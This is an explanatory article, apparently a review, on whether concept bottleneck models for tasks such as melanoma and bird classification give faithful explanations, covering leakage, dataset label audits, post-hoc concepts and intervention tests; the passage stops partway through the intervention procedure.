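# Can interpretable-by-design models be trusted in safety-critical use? Testing concept-based explanations beyond accuracy

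## Concept-based models and what a reviewer is asked to trust

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that bases its predictions on named properties, called concepts, that a person can recognise. Given a photograph of a mole, for example, such a model first computes scores for properties that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks or a blue-whitish veil, and then uses those scores to compute how likely the mole is to be a melanoma. An ordinary image classifier goes from pixels to diagnosis through many unnamed internal values, so a doctor who doubts the result has little to check. With a concept-based model, she can compare the concept scores with what she sees in the image, change any that look wrong and recompute the diagnosis.

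Researchers call such models interpretable by design, in contrast to models explained afterwards with a second tool. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) cites face-recognition and animal-identification systems from 2009 that predicted attributes before the final label, and that fell behind once neural networks trained directly on the final label became more accurate. Interest has since returned. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works, including two from 2020 and 50 from 2025. The approach has also reached language models. Guide Labs says its *Steerling-8B* (2026) can trace any text it generates to concepts a person can understand.

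### The case against explaining a black box afterwards

Much of the motivation comes from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Rudin defines a black box as a model that is either proprietary or too complicated for any person to comprehend. The common remedy is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the first and present it as the explanation. Rudin objects that this explanation has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched everything the original computes, it would be the original in readable form, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation model that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

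Even an explanation that matches a model's predictions may rely on different features. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin answers that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of a model that does not. She also criticises saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a classifier. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same, so they show a user which region matters but not what the network does with it.

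She proposes instead to constrain the form of the model so that people can follow it directly. For the COMPAS problem, she offers three if-then rules based on age, sex and prior offences, with error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from one Florida county. She also suggests a mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

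Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but her case is strongest for structured data, where inputs such as prior offences, unlike pixels, have meaning before anyone builds a model. Knab and colleagues hold that fully interpretable models commonly lose accuracy and are often impractical for images. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) similarly argues that an interpretable language model would have to be much larger to keep the same level of capability.

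Concept-based models are a compromise between these positions. A deep network still maps pixels to concepts, and only the later step, from concepts to prediction, is open to inspection. Rudin's argument therefore only partly applies to them. A rule list is its own explanation, whereas the scores in a concept-based explanation come from a network that is a black box by her definition.

### The concept bottleneck model

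The standard design is the concept bottleneck model, or CBM. Koh and colleagues write it as

y = f(g(x))

where x is the input, g maps it to k concept scores, and f maps those scores to the label y. Here g is the concept detector and f the label head. The input affects the label only through the k scores, hence "bottleneck". Their leading case is a radiologist who grades arthritis in a knee x-ray. She might want to know whether a narrow joint space contributed to the grade, or what the grade would become if the "bone spur" in the model's list were really an artefact of the image. The training data must contain the input, the label and the correct value of every concept, so experts have to annotate each image. In the knee task there are ten such concepts. Once in use, the model needs only the image.

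An invented example will serve for the rest of the discussion. Suppose a CBM scores a mole between 0 and 1 on irregular streaks, irregular dots and a blue-whitish veil, and its label head is

logit = −2 + 1.5 × streaks + 1.0 × dots + 2.0 × veil

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), converts the logit into a probability of melanoma. For one patient the detector gives streaks 0.2, dots 0.9 and veil 0.1. The logit is −2 + 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.6, a probability of about 0.35. The reviewer, who inspects the explanation before acting on it, can see that the dots supply most of the evidence for melanoma. She also sees obvious streaks in the image. If she sets the streaks score to 1, the streaks term rises from 0.3 to 1.5, the logit becomes +0.6 and the probability rises to about 0.65. A clinic that refers every patient with a probability above 0.5 would now refer this patient.

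Replacing a score and recomputing the label in this way is called an intervention. This one is partial because the other two scores stay as the model predicted them. How much interventions help real models has to be measured. Koh and colleagues caution that an intervention changes a value inside the model and nothing in the patient. They imagine a head that uses swelling to grade arthritis because the two occur together, although swelling does not cause arthritis. Correcting the swelling score can still improve the grade. Similarly, the weight of 1.5 on streaks shows that streaks help predict melanoma, but not whether they cause it.

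There are three ways to train the two halves, and the choice affects what the scores mean.

- In independent training, developers fit the detector to the annotated concepts and fit the head, separately, to the true concept values. In use the head then receives predicted scores, which it never met in training.
- In sequential training they fit the detector first and then fit the head to the detector's outputs, so the head can adapt to scores that are often wrong.
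- In joint training they fit both at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. With λ close to zero this becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concepts, and with a very large λ it approaches sequential training.

Joint training matters particularly to anyone who will rely on the scores, because errors in the diagnosis feed back into the concept detector. If a slightly inaccurate streaks score improves the diagnosis, training favours the inaccurate score. The score may then carry information that the word "streaks" does not cover, a problem researchers call leakage.

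### Variants

A plain CBM works well only if its concepts capture everything in the image that matters for the label. Knab and colleagues state this as a conditional independence, meaning that once the concepts are known, the input should give no further information about the label y. If border shape also helps to identify melanoma but is missing from the concept list, the model cannot use it. Most CBM variants were developed to address incomplete concept lists or the cost of annotation.

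The concept embedding model, or CEM, gives each concept more room. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, compute two vectors for concept i from the image, c⁺ for the case where the concept is present and c⁻ for the case where it is absent, along with a probability p that it is present. The head receives the mixture

c = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

and the reviewer sees only p. To intervene on streaks she sets p to 1, which replaces the mixture by c⁺. During training the developers make such replacements at random, so that the head learns to respond to them. The cost for the reviewer is easy to miss. Both vectors depend on the image, so two moles with the same streaks score of 0.2 can send different vectors to the head and receive different diagnoses. She can no longer redo the sum from the numbers on her screen.

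Post-hoc CBMs address the annotation problem. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a trained network and leave it frozen. For each concept, they collect images with and without it (50 pairs per concept in their experiments) and find the direction in the network's internal representation that best separates the two groups. The concept score of a new image is its projection onto that direction, and a sparse linear head maps the scores to the label. For skin lesions, they used eight concepts from a different dataset than the one used to train the network. Where no annotated images exist, a model that links text and images can supply the direction from the concept's name. A projection is not a probability and has no fixed upper limit, so a reviewer who wants to record that a lesion definitely has streaks has no obvious number to enter.

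The last group adds an unlabeled channel alongside the concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a simple version, which gives the bottleneck extra units with no assigned concept, meant to capture whatever the list lacks. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) develops the idea into a full model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a hybrid in which a second predictor works directly from the frozen network and adds its output to that of the concept head. Accuracy tends to recover, but the label no longer depends on the concepts alone. Koh and colleagues point out that the channel may also carry information about streaks, so correcting the streaks score corrects only part of what the model uses.

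Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, distinguish two properties. A model is functionally interpretable if a person can follow the function that produces the label, and representation-interpretable if every input to that function has a human meaning. Suppose the melanoma formula gains a term 3 × z, where z is an unlabelled unit that equals +1 or −1. A person could still follow the formula, but the sign of z would decide every diagnosis regardless of the concepts, because the rest of the formula only ranges from −2 to 2.5. In the knee model of Koh and colleagues, by contrast, the inputs to the head are all clinical concepts, but the head is a small three-layer neural network, so nobody can check its output by adding up a few terms.

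A model can still use a spare channel when its concept list is complete. Debot and Marra give the example of a label that is true when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear head cannot express this rule, so a model with a linear head and a spare channel will use the channel even though the two concepts determine the label.

### Four claims behind one explanation

The reviewer in the melanoma example sees three scores, three weights and a probability of 0.35. If she relies on them, she accepts four claims, each of which can be false even when others are true.

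A reviewer is asked to trust, among other things, that the concept scores are grounded, meaning that the streaks score depends on the part of the image a dermatologist would use to recognise streaks. Rudin describes a neural network for chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of equipment, not the state of the patient. She believes an interpretable model would have exposed the fault. It is doubtful that a CBM would. If the streaks detector had picked up on a printed mark, the display would still show "streaks 0.2", because the list has no entry for printed marks.

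Another claim is that the label follows from the concept scores. In a plain CBM with a linear head, this is true by construction, and the reviewer can check the arithmetic by hand. In a CEM or a model with an extra channel, the claim has to be tested. Even in a plain CBM it holds only arithmetically, because a score may encode information beyond the concept it is named after.

She also assumes that a correction has the expected effect. Setting streaks to 1 should raise the probability, and corrections across many patients should make the diagnoses more accurate. The previous claim does not guarantee this. Koh and colleagues note that a head trained on predicted scores has learned from values that are distributed differently from the true ones, which are what a correction supplies.

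The remaining claim is that a person decides better with the explanation than without it. Even if the display is perfectly accurate, a reviewer may overrule a correct diagnosis, or accept an incorrect one because the list looks professional. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

Researchers test some of these claims more than others. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) lists the three measures researchers commonly use to judge such models: label accuracy, concept accuracy, and "intervenability", which measures whether the label improves as a user supplies more correct concepts. Intervenability is relevant to the claim about corrections, and concept accuracy is indirectly relevant to the claim about grounding, but none of the three measures involves a reviewer.

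### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. They describe a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending along with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, they argue, this may be the worst case, because the judge then has a reason not to check further. The melanoma weights show how easily an explanation can be plausible. Positive weights on streaks, dots and veil would satisfy a dermatologist even if the streaks detector responded to something other than streaks.

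Researchers disagree about whether interpretable design guarantees faithfulness. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, hold that inherently interpretable models "naturally provide faithful explanations by revealing their decision logic". Jacovi and Goldberg, replying to an earlier argument by Rudin, say that inherent interpretability is a claim until someone proves it, and that such models should face the same tests as explanations added afterwards. Their example is attention, the weights a language model uses to combine the words of its input. Researchers treated attention as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that view. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) makes the same observation about many designs meant to be inherently interpretable.

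Rudin's side seems right almost by definition for the models she mainly had in mind, such as short rule lists. For a CBM, the guarantee covers only the step from the scores to the label. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* takes a middle position that fits CBMs, arguing that an interpretable design does not ensure faithful reasoning but does make a spurious step easier to find. CBM developers have begun to say something similar. *AnyBottle* (2026), which presents a method for building compact bottlenecks, warns that a plausible concept explanation can create unwarranted trust whether or not it is accurate, and treats this as a risk for the whole CBM literature.

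Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness. Counterexamples to perfect faithfulness nearly always exist, so they suggest asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) discusses how to gather the evidence. It first argues that people need explanations when the problem statement is incomplete, not simply when the stakes are high. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so people want to see the reasons for a decision to catch failures that nobody thought to test for. Aircraft collision avoidance systems, by contrast, run without explanations because engineers have studied the problem well and validated the systems in practice.

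"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" sorts evaluations into three levels. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects, only a formal proxy for explanation quality, such as the number of terms in a linear head. Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often without special training, a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the three melanoma scores and the weights. Application-grounded evaluation has experts perform the real task, such as dermatologists diagnosing patients with and without the concept list.

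If someone has annotated the images, computation alone can provide most of the evidence about grounding, how much the label depends on the scores, and the effect of corrections. Testing the claim about better decisions requires human participants, who must be clinicians if the model is for clinical use.

Results at one level do not always carry over to another. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formal stand-ins most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that they track something useful. Good results with people, however, do not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words played no part in the answers.

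## What task and concept accuracy leave unproven

Results from the field's standard test set, a collection of bird photographs, show that high task accuracy (the share of labels that a model predicts correctly) and high concept accuracy (the share of concept values it predicts correctly) do not guarantee that a concept's score depends on that concept. Even if the melanoma model is right about 95% of its concept values, its streaks score may not depend on streaks.

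### Concept labels that give away the species

The CUB-200-2011 (CUB) dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one crowd worker recorded which of 312 visual attributes were present, such as a hooked bill or a yellow wing, and how certain they were. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues replaced these records with one set of labels per species, giving every photograph of a species the attributes that workers had marked in most of its photographs. They also dropped attributes that occurred in too few species, which left 112 concepts. Most CBM research on CUB uses this version.

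Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared class-level labels with workers' labels for individual images and found that they agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Some class-level labels give a leg colour for a bird whose legs are out of sight. More often, in about 65% of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent, which can happen when the males and females of a species look different. Workers' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch, since agreement was only about 84% among pairs where the worker was fully certain.

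With class-level labels, a model can reach high concept accuracy without detecting the concepts in the photograph. All photographs of one species share the same 112 concept values, and each species has its own list. A model that recognises the species by any means can therefore fill in the whole list and score 100% on concepts without using the bill or the wing. It would even give the correct leg colour for a bird whose legs are hidden by tall grass. A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would score only about 82%. Saralajew and colleagues trained a CBM and a CEM on class-level labels, and both reached about 95%. The researchers argue that a model can get that far above 82% only by predicting concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

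The same thing could happen in a clinic. If annotators saved time by giving every melanoma image the concept values from a textbook description of melanoma, a detector could predict the "streaks" label perfectly by recognising melanoma from other features. Its streaks score would then indicate only whether it had recognised melanoma.

For the audit, Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the workers' per-image concept values alone, without the photographs, to test how much of the species accuracy the concepts could account for. The best classifier, a small neural network, named the right species for 37.5% of the test photographs, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Widely used CBMs and CEMs reportedly reach 70% or more. A classifier given every annotated concept therefore identifies about half as many birds as models that supposedly predict species from those concepts.

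### Where the extra accuracy comes from

One explanation is that the label depends on more than the displayed scores. Saralajew and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that receives only a trained model's concept scores and predicts the species from them. If the scores contain everything the model uses, the probe should do about as well as the model. A CEM trained on class-level labels identified 76.9% of the birds, and the probe identified 69.7%. With per-image labels, the gap was wider, with the CEM at 67.5% and the probe at 52.2%. The same kind of probe roughly matched the CEM's accuracy when it received the internal vectors, which the reviewer never sees, so the gap is not due to a weak probe.

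For a plain CBM, whose head receives only the scores, the gap was 3.6 points with class-level labels and 1.0 with per-image labels, and part of it may come from differences in how the head and the probe were trained. The displayed scores therefore account for nearly all of the CBM's predictions. But a probe on those scores reaches 69%, far above the 37.5% that the annotated concepts support, so the scores must contain species information that the annotations lack.

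To find out how this information gets into the concept scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models that differed mainly in how much of the photograph each score could depend on. ResNet50, a common image network, combines information from most or all of the image. A BagNet computes each of its features from one small square patch, and the concept score is the best match among all patches. The researchers trained the models only on class-level concept labels, then used a probe to measure how well the frozen scores predicted the species.

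| Area available to each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels (BagNet-33) | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels (BagNet-17) | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels (BagNet-9) | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel patches in images 224 pixels wide, the scores predict the species about as well as the annotated concepts do. Most of the additional species information in the ResNet50 scores therefore seems to come from outside any local patch. The smallest patches cannot contain a whole wing pattern or bill shape, and concept accuracy falls as the patches shrink. Saralajew and colleagues add that changing the network may alter more than the patch size, so the table does not show exactly how much each cause contributes to the accuracy.

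Training the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species raised the species accuracy of its scores from 43% to 55% and lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues had found a similar effect in knee x-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). They trained CBMs with a single concept each and measured the error in the predicted arthritis grade. For one of the ten concepts, predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave a root mean square error of 0.80. A jointly trained model limited to the same concept had an error of 0.44, so its one score must have contained much more information than the concept's value.

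Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to any particular concept. In a standard CBM, the raw score for a concept is the product of three quantities: the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. Only the cosine measures how well the image matches the concept. In the CBM that Saralajew and colleagues analysed, the two lengths explained 99.7% of the variance in the scores, and images with long feature vectors tended to switch on many concepts at once. Fixing both lengths at 1 removed most of the information the label head had been using, and species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, but concept accuracy only fell from 82.8% to 81.6%.

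### Whether a score depends on the right part of the image

If species information reaches the scores from all over the photograph, a score for a wing concept may not depend on the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues investigated this in 2021 by computing saliency maps for individual concept scores. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. The maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three saliency methods they tried, in both jointly and independently trained models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports the same spread over the whole bird regardless of the training method, with the eyes most prominent.

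In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) measure whether a model predicts a concept from the right part of the image. For each photograph that contains the concept, they place a box of fixed size around the peak of the concept's saliency map and check whether the annotated body part lies inside it. The "concept trustworthiness score" is the share of photographs that pass for each concept, averaged over all concepts. According to a summary by Saralajew and colleagues, most concepts of standard CBMs fail the test on eight different networks. Huang and colleagues suspect that the cause is average pooling, a routine step that blends the features of all image regions before the model predicts any concept.

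A saliency map can be misleading, and Margeloiu and colleagues warned that existing saliency methods may be ill-equipped for concept models. A more direct test is to remove the evidence and see whether the score falls. After Huang and colleagues removed the bird's head from one photograph, the predicted probability of a grey forehead fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) masked parts of CUB photographs to test a CEM and a probabilistic variant of the CBM. Concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points, whether the mask covered the relevant region or an irrelevant one.

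The BagNet model in the 2026 audit can be checked without saliency maps, because each score can be traced to the exact patch that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the named body part, for concepts that were present and correctly predicted.

| Body part | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
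| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The model trained on class-level labels used the head to predict concepts about other parts of the bird. The head is the best single clue to the species, and under class-level labels the species determines every concept, so the patch that best predicts "striped wing" may well show an eye and a bill. Per-image labels make this shortcut less reliable because the wing pattern can then vary within a species, but the problem remained, especially for tails and legs. Restricting a score to a small patch therefore limits how much of the image it can depend on, but which patch the model uses depends on the labels.

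Saralajew and colleagues then blurred the body part for each concept present in a photograph and recorded the change in that concept's score. Blurring makes any image look unusual, so they also blurred random areas for comparison. The CEM's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034 when the relevant part was blurred, only 0.017 more than when a random area was. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of the cases, while a reviewer watching the concept scores would have seen almost no movement.

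The BagNet model responded much more strongly. Its scores fell by 0.437, which is 0.355 more than under a random mask, but they run from −1 to 1, so these numbers cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones. Much of this response again came from the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for those parts' concepts by 0.135.

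These results also matter when people correct concept scores. A label head learns how to use a score from the values it receives in training. If the "curved bill" score actually measures how much the whole bird resembles a certain species, the head will use it as evidence for that species. A person who looks at the bill and changes the score is judging only the bill, but the head will still treat the score as overall resemblance. Saralajew and colleagues tested only whether scores measure the concepts they are named for, not the effect of interventions.

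### Noisy and incomplete annotations

High accuracy on CUB does not by itself prove a fault. The per-image labels are rough because only one worker labelled each photograph, marking each attribute yes or no, and some records list body and tail attributes for photographs that show only a head. A network can use degrees of colour or curvature that yes-or-no labels discard, so it may legitimately exceed 37.5%. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat that figure as the centre of a reference band, not a ceiling. The 82% is open to a similar objection. Some of the disagreement comes from workers' mistakes, which majority voting was meant to remove, so a perfect observer might agree with the class-level labels somewhat more often.

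The concept list is also incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage can then be necessary and harmless. Saralajew and colleagues accept this, but they demand that researchers identify the source of the extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts. To find it, they recommend reporting the accuracy of a probe on the frozen scores, the accuracy that the annotations alone support, and localisation or occlusion checks where the data allow.

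This objection is stronger against the 37.5% figure than against the occlusion test. Rough labels could explain why a network identifies more birds than the annotations allow, but they less easily explain why its wing score stays the same when the wing is covered.

The audit covers only one dataset, so it is less certain how far the findings extend beyond birds. In the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used, each image has its own concept values. Two knees with the same grade can therefore have different concepts, so a model cannot use the lookup shortcut in the same form. The ten knee concepts are also nearly complete. In the experiments of Margeloiu and colleagues, predicting the grade from the true values of all ten gave an error of 0.16, while the CBMs had errors between 0.42 and 0.44. The CBMs were thus less accurate than the concepts permit, which leaves no surplus accuracy to explain.

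Concept accuracy can mislead even with per-image labels, because a detector can raise it by favouring the more common answer. On the per-image CUB labels, the CEM had a concept accuracy of 79.8% and the BagNet model 74.8%. But the BagNet model more often gave an image with a concept a higher score than an image without it, about 70% of the time compared with about 67% for the CEM.

### Why meaningless concepts can support accurate predictions

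Task accuracy proves even less for post-hoc CBMs, which learn their concepts from a separate dataset or from a vision-language model's labels. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that a meaningless concept layer can support accurate predictions.

A small invented case makes the reason clear. Suppose a frozen network summarises each mole by two internal values, a and b, and computes its melanoma logit as 3a − b. Someone inserts two "concepts" with arbitrary weights and gives them medical names:

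streaks = 2a + b

dots = a + b

A label head with weights 4 and −5 then computes 4 × streaks − 5 × dots = 3a − b, which is the original logit for every patient. The head only unscrambles the two values, so the model is exactly as accurate as before, but the reviewer sees named scores and weights that look like any other concept explanation.

Schmalwasser and colleagues derive the general result under the following assumptions. The network's internal representation r has d values but lies in a flat subspace of only m dimensions, so r = Uz, where z has m values and U is a fixed matrix with orthonormal columns. The original classifier applies linear weights W and then a softmax, which converts the outputs to probabilities. The random concept layer has K ≥ m concepts and computes c = σ(Pr), where P is a random matrix and σ is an invertible function. A head can then recover the original prediction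 as follows.

1. It inverts σ, which gives Pr = PUz.
2. Because P is random, the columns of PU are linearly independent with probability 1. The pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ therefore returns z exactly.
3. Multiplying z by U restores r, and the original weights W do the rest.

Put together, the head is

h(c) = softmax(W U (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c))

and it agrees with the original network on every input. In a standard post-hoc CBM, σ leaves the values unchanged, so this head is an ordinary linear one before the softmax.

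Real representations may lie on a curved surface instead of a flat subspace, and here Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. It states that projecting a set of points onto enough random directions approximately preserves the distances between them. Images that the network keeps apart will then stay apart in the random concept scores, and a sufficiently flexible head can still separate the classes. In the version of the lemma for smooth surfaces, the number of directions needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension m but only with the logarithm of d. A few hundred meaningless concepts might therefore be enough for a network with thousands of internal values. The argument assumes that representations lie near such a surface, which is supported by evidence in common cases but not guaranteed.

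They froze random concept layers of increasing size and trained only a regularised linear head. As the number of random concepts grew, accuracy approached the original network's on CUB, on two collections of small everyday images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and on a synthetic dataset. Post-hoc CBMs with named concepts did only marginally better than those with the same number of random ones.

### Concepts learned from other images or from another model's labels

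Because label accuracy cannot distinguish good concepts from random ones, Schmalwasser and colleagues examine the concept layer directly. They call it faithful if it minimises the expected error of the concept scores on images from the actual task. This differs from Jacovi and Goldberg's faithfulness because it covers only whether the scores match the true concepts, not how the head uses them.

Their main test is a 36-class task on Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with known shape, colour and texture. They evaluated each concept layer both with the head trained on its scores and with a fixed head that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes. Unlike a trained head, the fixed head cannot learn to compensate for wrong concept scores.

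| Source of the concept training data | Concept accuracy on the task | Task accuracy, trained head | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Visually different images, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, true labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
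| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

CLIP and DINOv3 supply labels by comparing an image with the text of a concept, while Grounding DINO is an object detector that searches an image for what a text describes. With a trained head, all six models have perfect or nearly perfect task accuracy. With the correct rule instead, the model built on Grounding DINO's labels barely beats guessing, which would give about 3%, even though its concept accuracy is 85%. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that the detector often missed concepts that were present. If most concepts are absent, a layer that learns to predict "absent" can still be right about most concept values.

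The poor result for visually different images comes from covariate shift, meaning that the concept keeps its definition while the images change. A "striped" direction learned from abstract patterns may not pick out striped objects. The borrowed skin-lesion concepts of Yuksekgonul and colleagues carry the same risk. To estimate the damage, Schmalwasser and colleagues borrow a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

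concept error on the task ≤ concept error on the other dataset + ½ × divergence + further terms

The further terms depend on sample size and on how well a single rule could fit both datasets, and the authors treat them as constant or negligible. They estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. If its error rate is ε, the divergence is about 2(1 − 2ε), which ranges from 0 for a classifier that guesses at random (ε = 0.5) to 2 for one that never errs (ε = 0).

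This metric is attractive because it requires no concept labels for the task. On Elements, it correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy between datasets. The correlation was also above 0.85 in a comparison between CUB and Broden, a collection of images with concept annotations, but that comparison involved only two datasets. The bound is a weak guarantee. If the classifier errs on 10% of images, the divergence is 1.6 and the bound allows an extra concept error of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The metric is more useful for choosing among candidate datasets than for certifying one. It also assumes that the concept means the same thing in both datasets, but two groups of dermatologists may define it differently.

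Labels from a vision-language model avoid the change of dataset but bring in errors of their own. Whether these do harm depends on their pattern. Let c̃(x) be the label that the model supplies for image x, c*(x) the true one, and f(x) the frozen network's internal representation. After training on c̃, the remaining pull of the true labels on the concept layer is proportional to the average of

(c̃(x) − c*(x)) ⊗ f(x)

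where ⊗ multiplies every label error by every internal value. (The derivation assumes a linear concept layer with a matching loss function and training that reaches its optimum.) If this average is zero, better labels would not have changed the result. That is the case when the labels are correct, and also when the errors are unrelated to anything the network represents. In the table, true labels with 25% random errors still produced a concept accuracy of 98%.

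Consistent labelling mistakes do not cancel out. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a vision-language model that labels an image "boat" whenever it contains water. The concept layer then learns to detect water, but its output is displayed as "boat". Similarly, if a vision-language model mistook hairs lying across a mole for streaks, the melanoma model would learn to label hairs as streaks.

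They propose measuring both the size of the label errors and their correlation with the network's internal values, since only large errors that are also correlated should cause trouble. On Elements, and on the first 50 CUB concepts, the errors of all three vision-language models correlated significantly with the internal values, while random errors did not. The metric is less convincing as a way to rank the models. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), so it is the preferred source by this criterion. But with the correct rule as head, the order reversed, and Grounding DINO scored 4%, CLIP 54% and DINOv3 78%. Computing the correlation also requires true concept labels, which these methods are meant to avoid, so a developer would have to annotate at least a sample of task images by hand.

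### Automatically extracted concepts

Some newer methods take their concepts from the network itself instead of a prepared list. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal representation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) applied one to CLIP and then matched each feature with a word from a large vocabulary. The paper notes that sparsity does not guarantee features that people can interpret.

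In 2026, several methods use language models to name the concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) extracts features from a trained image classifier. A multimodal language model names the features and marks which training images contain each one, and a CBM is trained on those marks. The instructions forbid the language model to use class names as concepts, because a concept called "melanoma" would make the explanation circular. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* presents the method as a way to help people decide whether to trust a model in safety-critical applications. The method achieved the highest accuracy among the CBMs compared on tasks such as identifying bird species and skin lesions, using only five concepts per prediction.

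The five-concept limit is meant to keep unwanted information out, but the researchers leave leakage to future work and concede that black-box models remain more accurate. They also describe difficulty ensuring that the language model annotated the images correctly. Any systematic error in the annotations would pass into the concept layer in the way Schmalwasser and colleagues describe. Concept accuracy measured against the same annotations would not reveal the error, since both sides of the comparison would share it.

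*Concepts from Representations* (2026) adds a screening step. A multimodal model summarises the images that activate a feature most strongly, and a language model then scores the resulting concepts. The language model is prompted to give high scores only to concepts that are visible, useful for telling classes apart and free of shortcuts such as descriptions of the background. This can remove a feature whose summary mentions the background, but a feature with an acceptable summary may still respond to the background in images that were not summarised. Detecting that would require an occlusion test of the kind described above.

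*AnyBottle* is the most explicit about what remains unchecked. It builds a bottleneck from a pool of sparse-autoencoder features, adding those that most reduce its disagreement with a black-box "teacher". The paper states that this selects concepts for matching the teacher, not for being correct, so the bottleneck will reproduce any shortcut the teacher relies on. An automated agent names the features and can edit images to test, for example, whether a feature responds to colour or to shape. The paper lists verifying those names as an open problem and suggests an explicit grounding check as future work.

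For now they recommend that a person review the names, which they argue is feasible for a small set of concepts but not for thousands of features. On several datasets of everyday objects and animals, 27 concepts or fewer were enough to reach 90% of the model's full accuracy. A set of skin-lesion images with seven diagnoses needed 135 concepts to reach the same level and more than 270 to reach 98%, and a dermatologist would have to check the name of each one.

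## Testing a model by correcting its concepts

High concept accuracy does not show that a model uses its concepts the way their names suggest. Changing the concept scores and observing the label tests this more directly. Researchers usually do this with a program that replaces some predicted concept values with the annotated ones, as a careful human reviewer would, and checks whether the labels become more accurate.

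### The procedure

For an image x with k concepts, the standard test has five steps.

1. The concept detector computes the scores ĉ = g(x).
2. A selection rule picks a set S of up to b concepts, where b is the budget.
3. The program replaces ĉᵢ with the true value cᵢ for every concept i in S and leaves the other scores as they are.
4. The label head recomputes the label from this mixed list.
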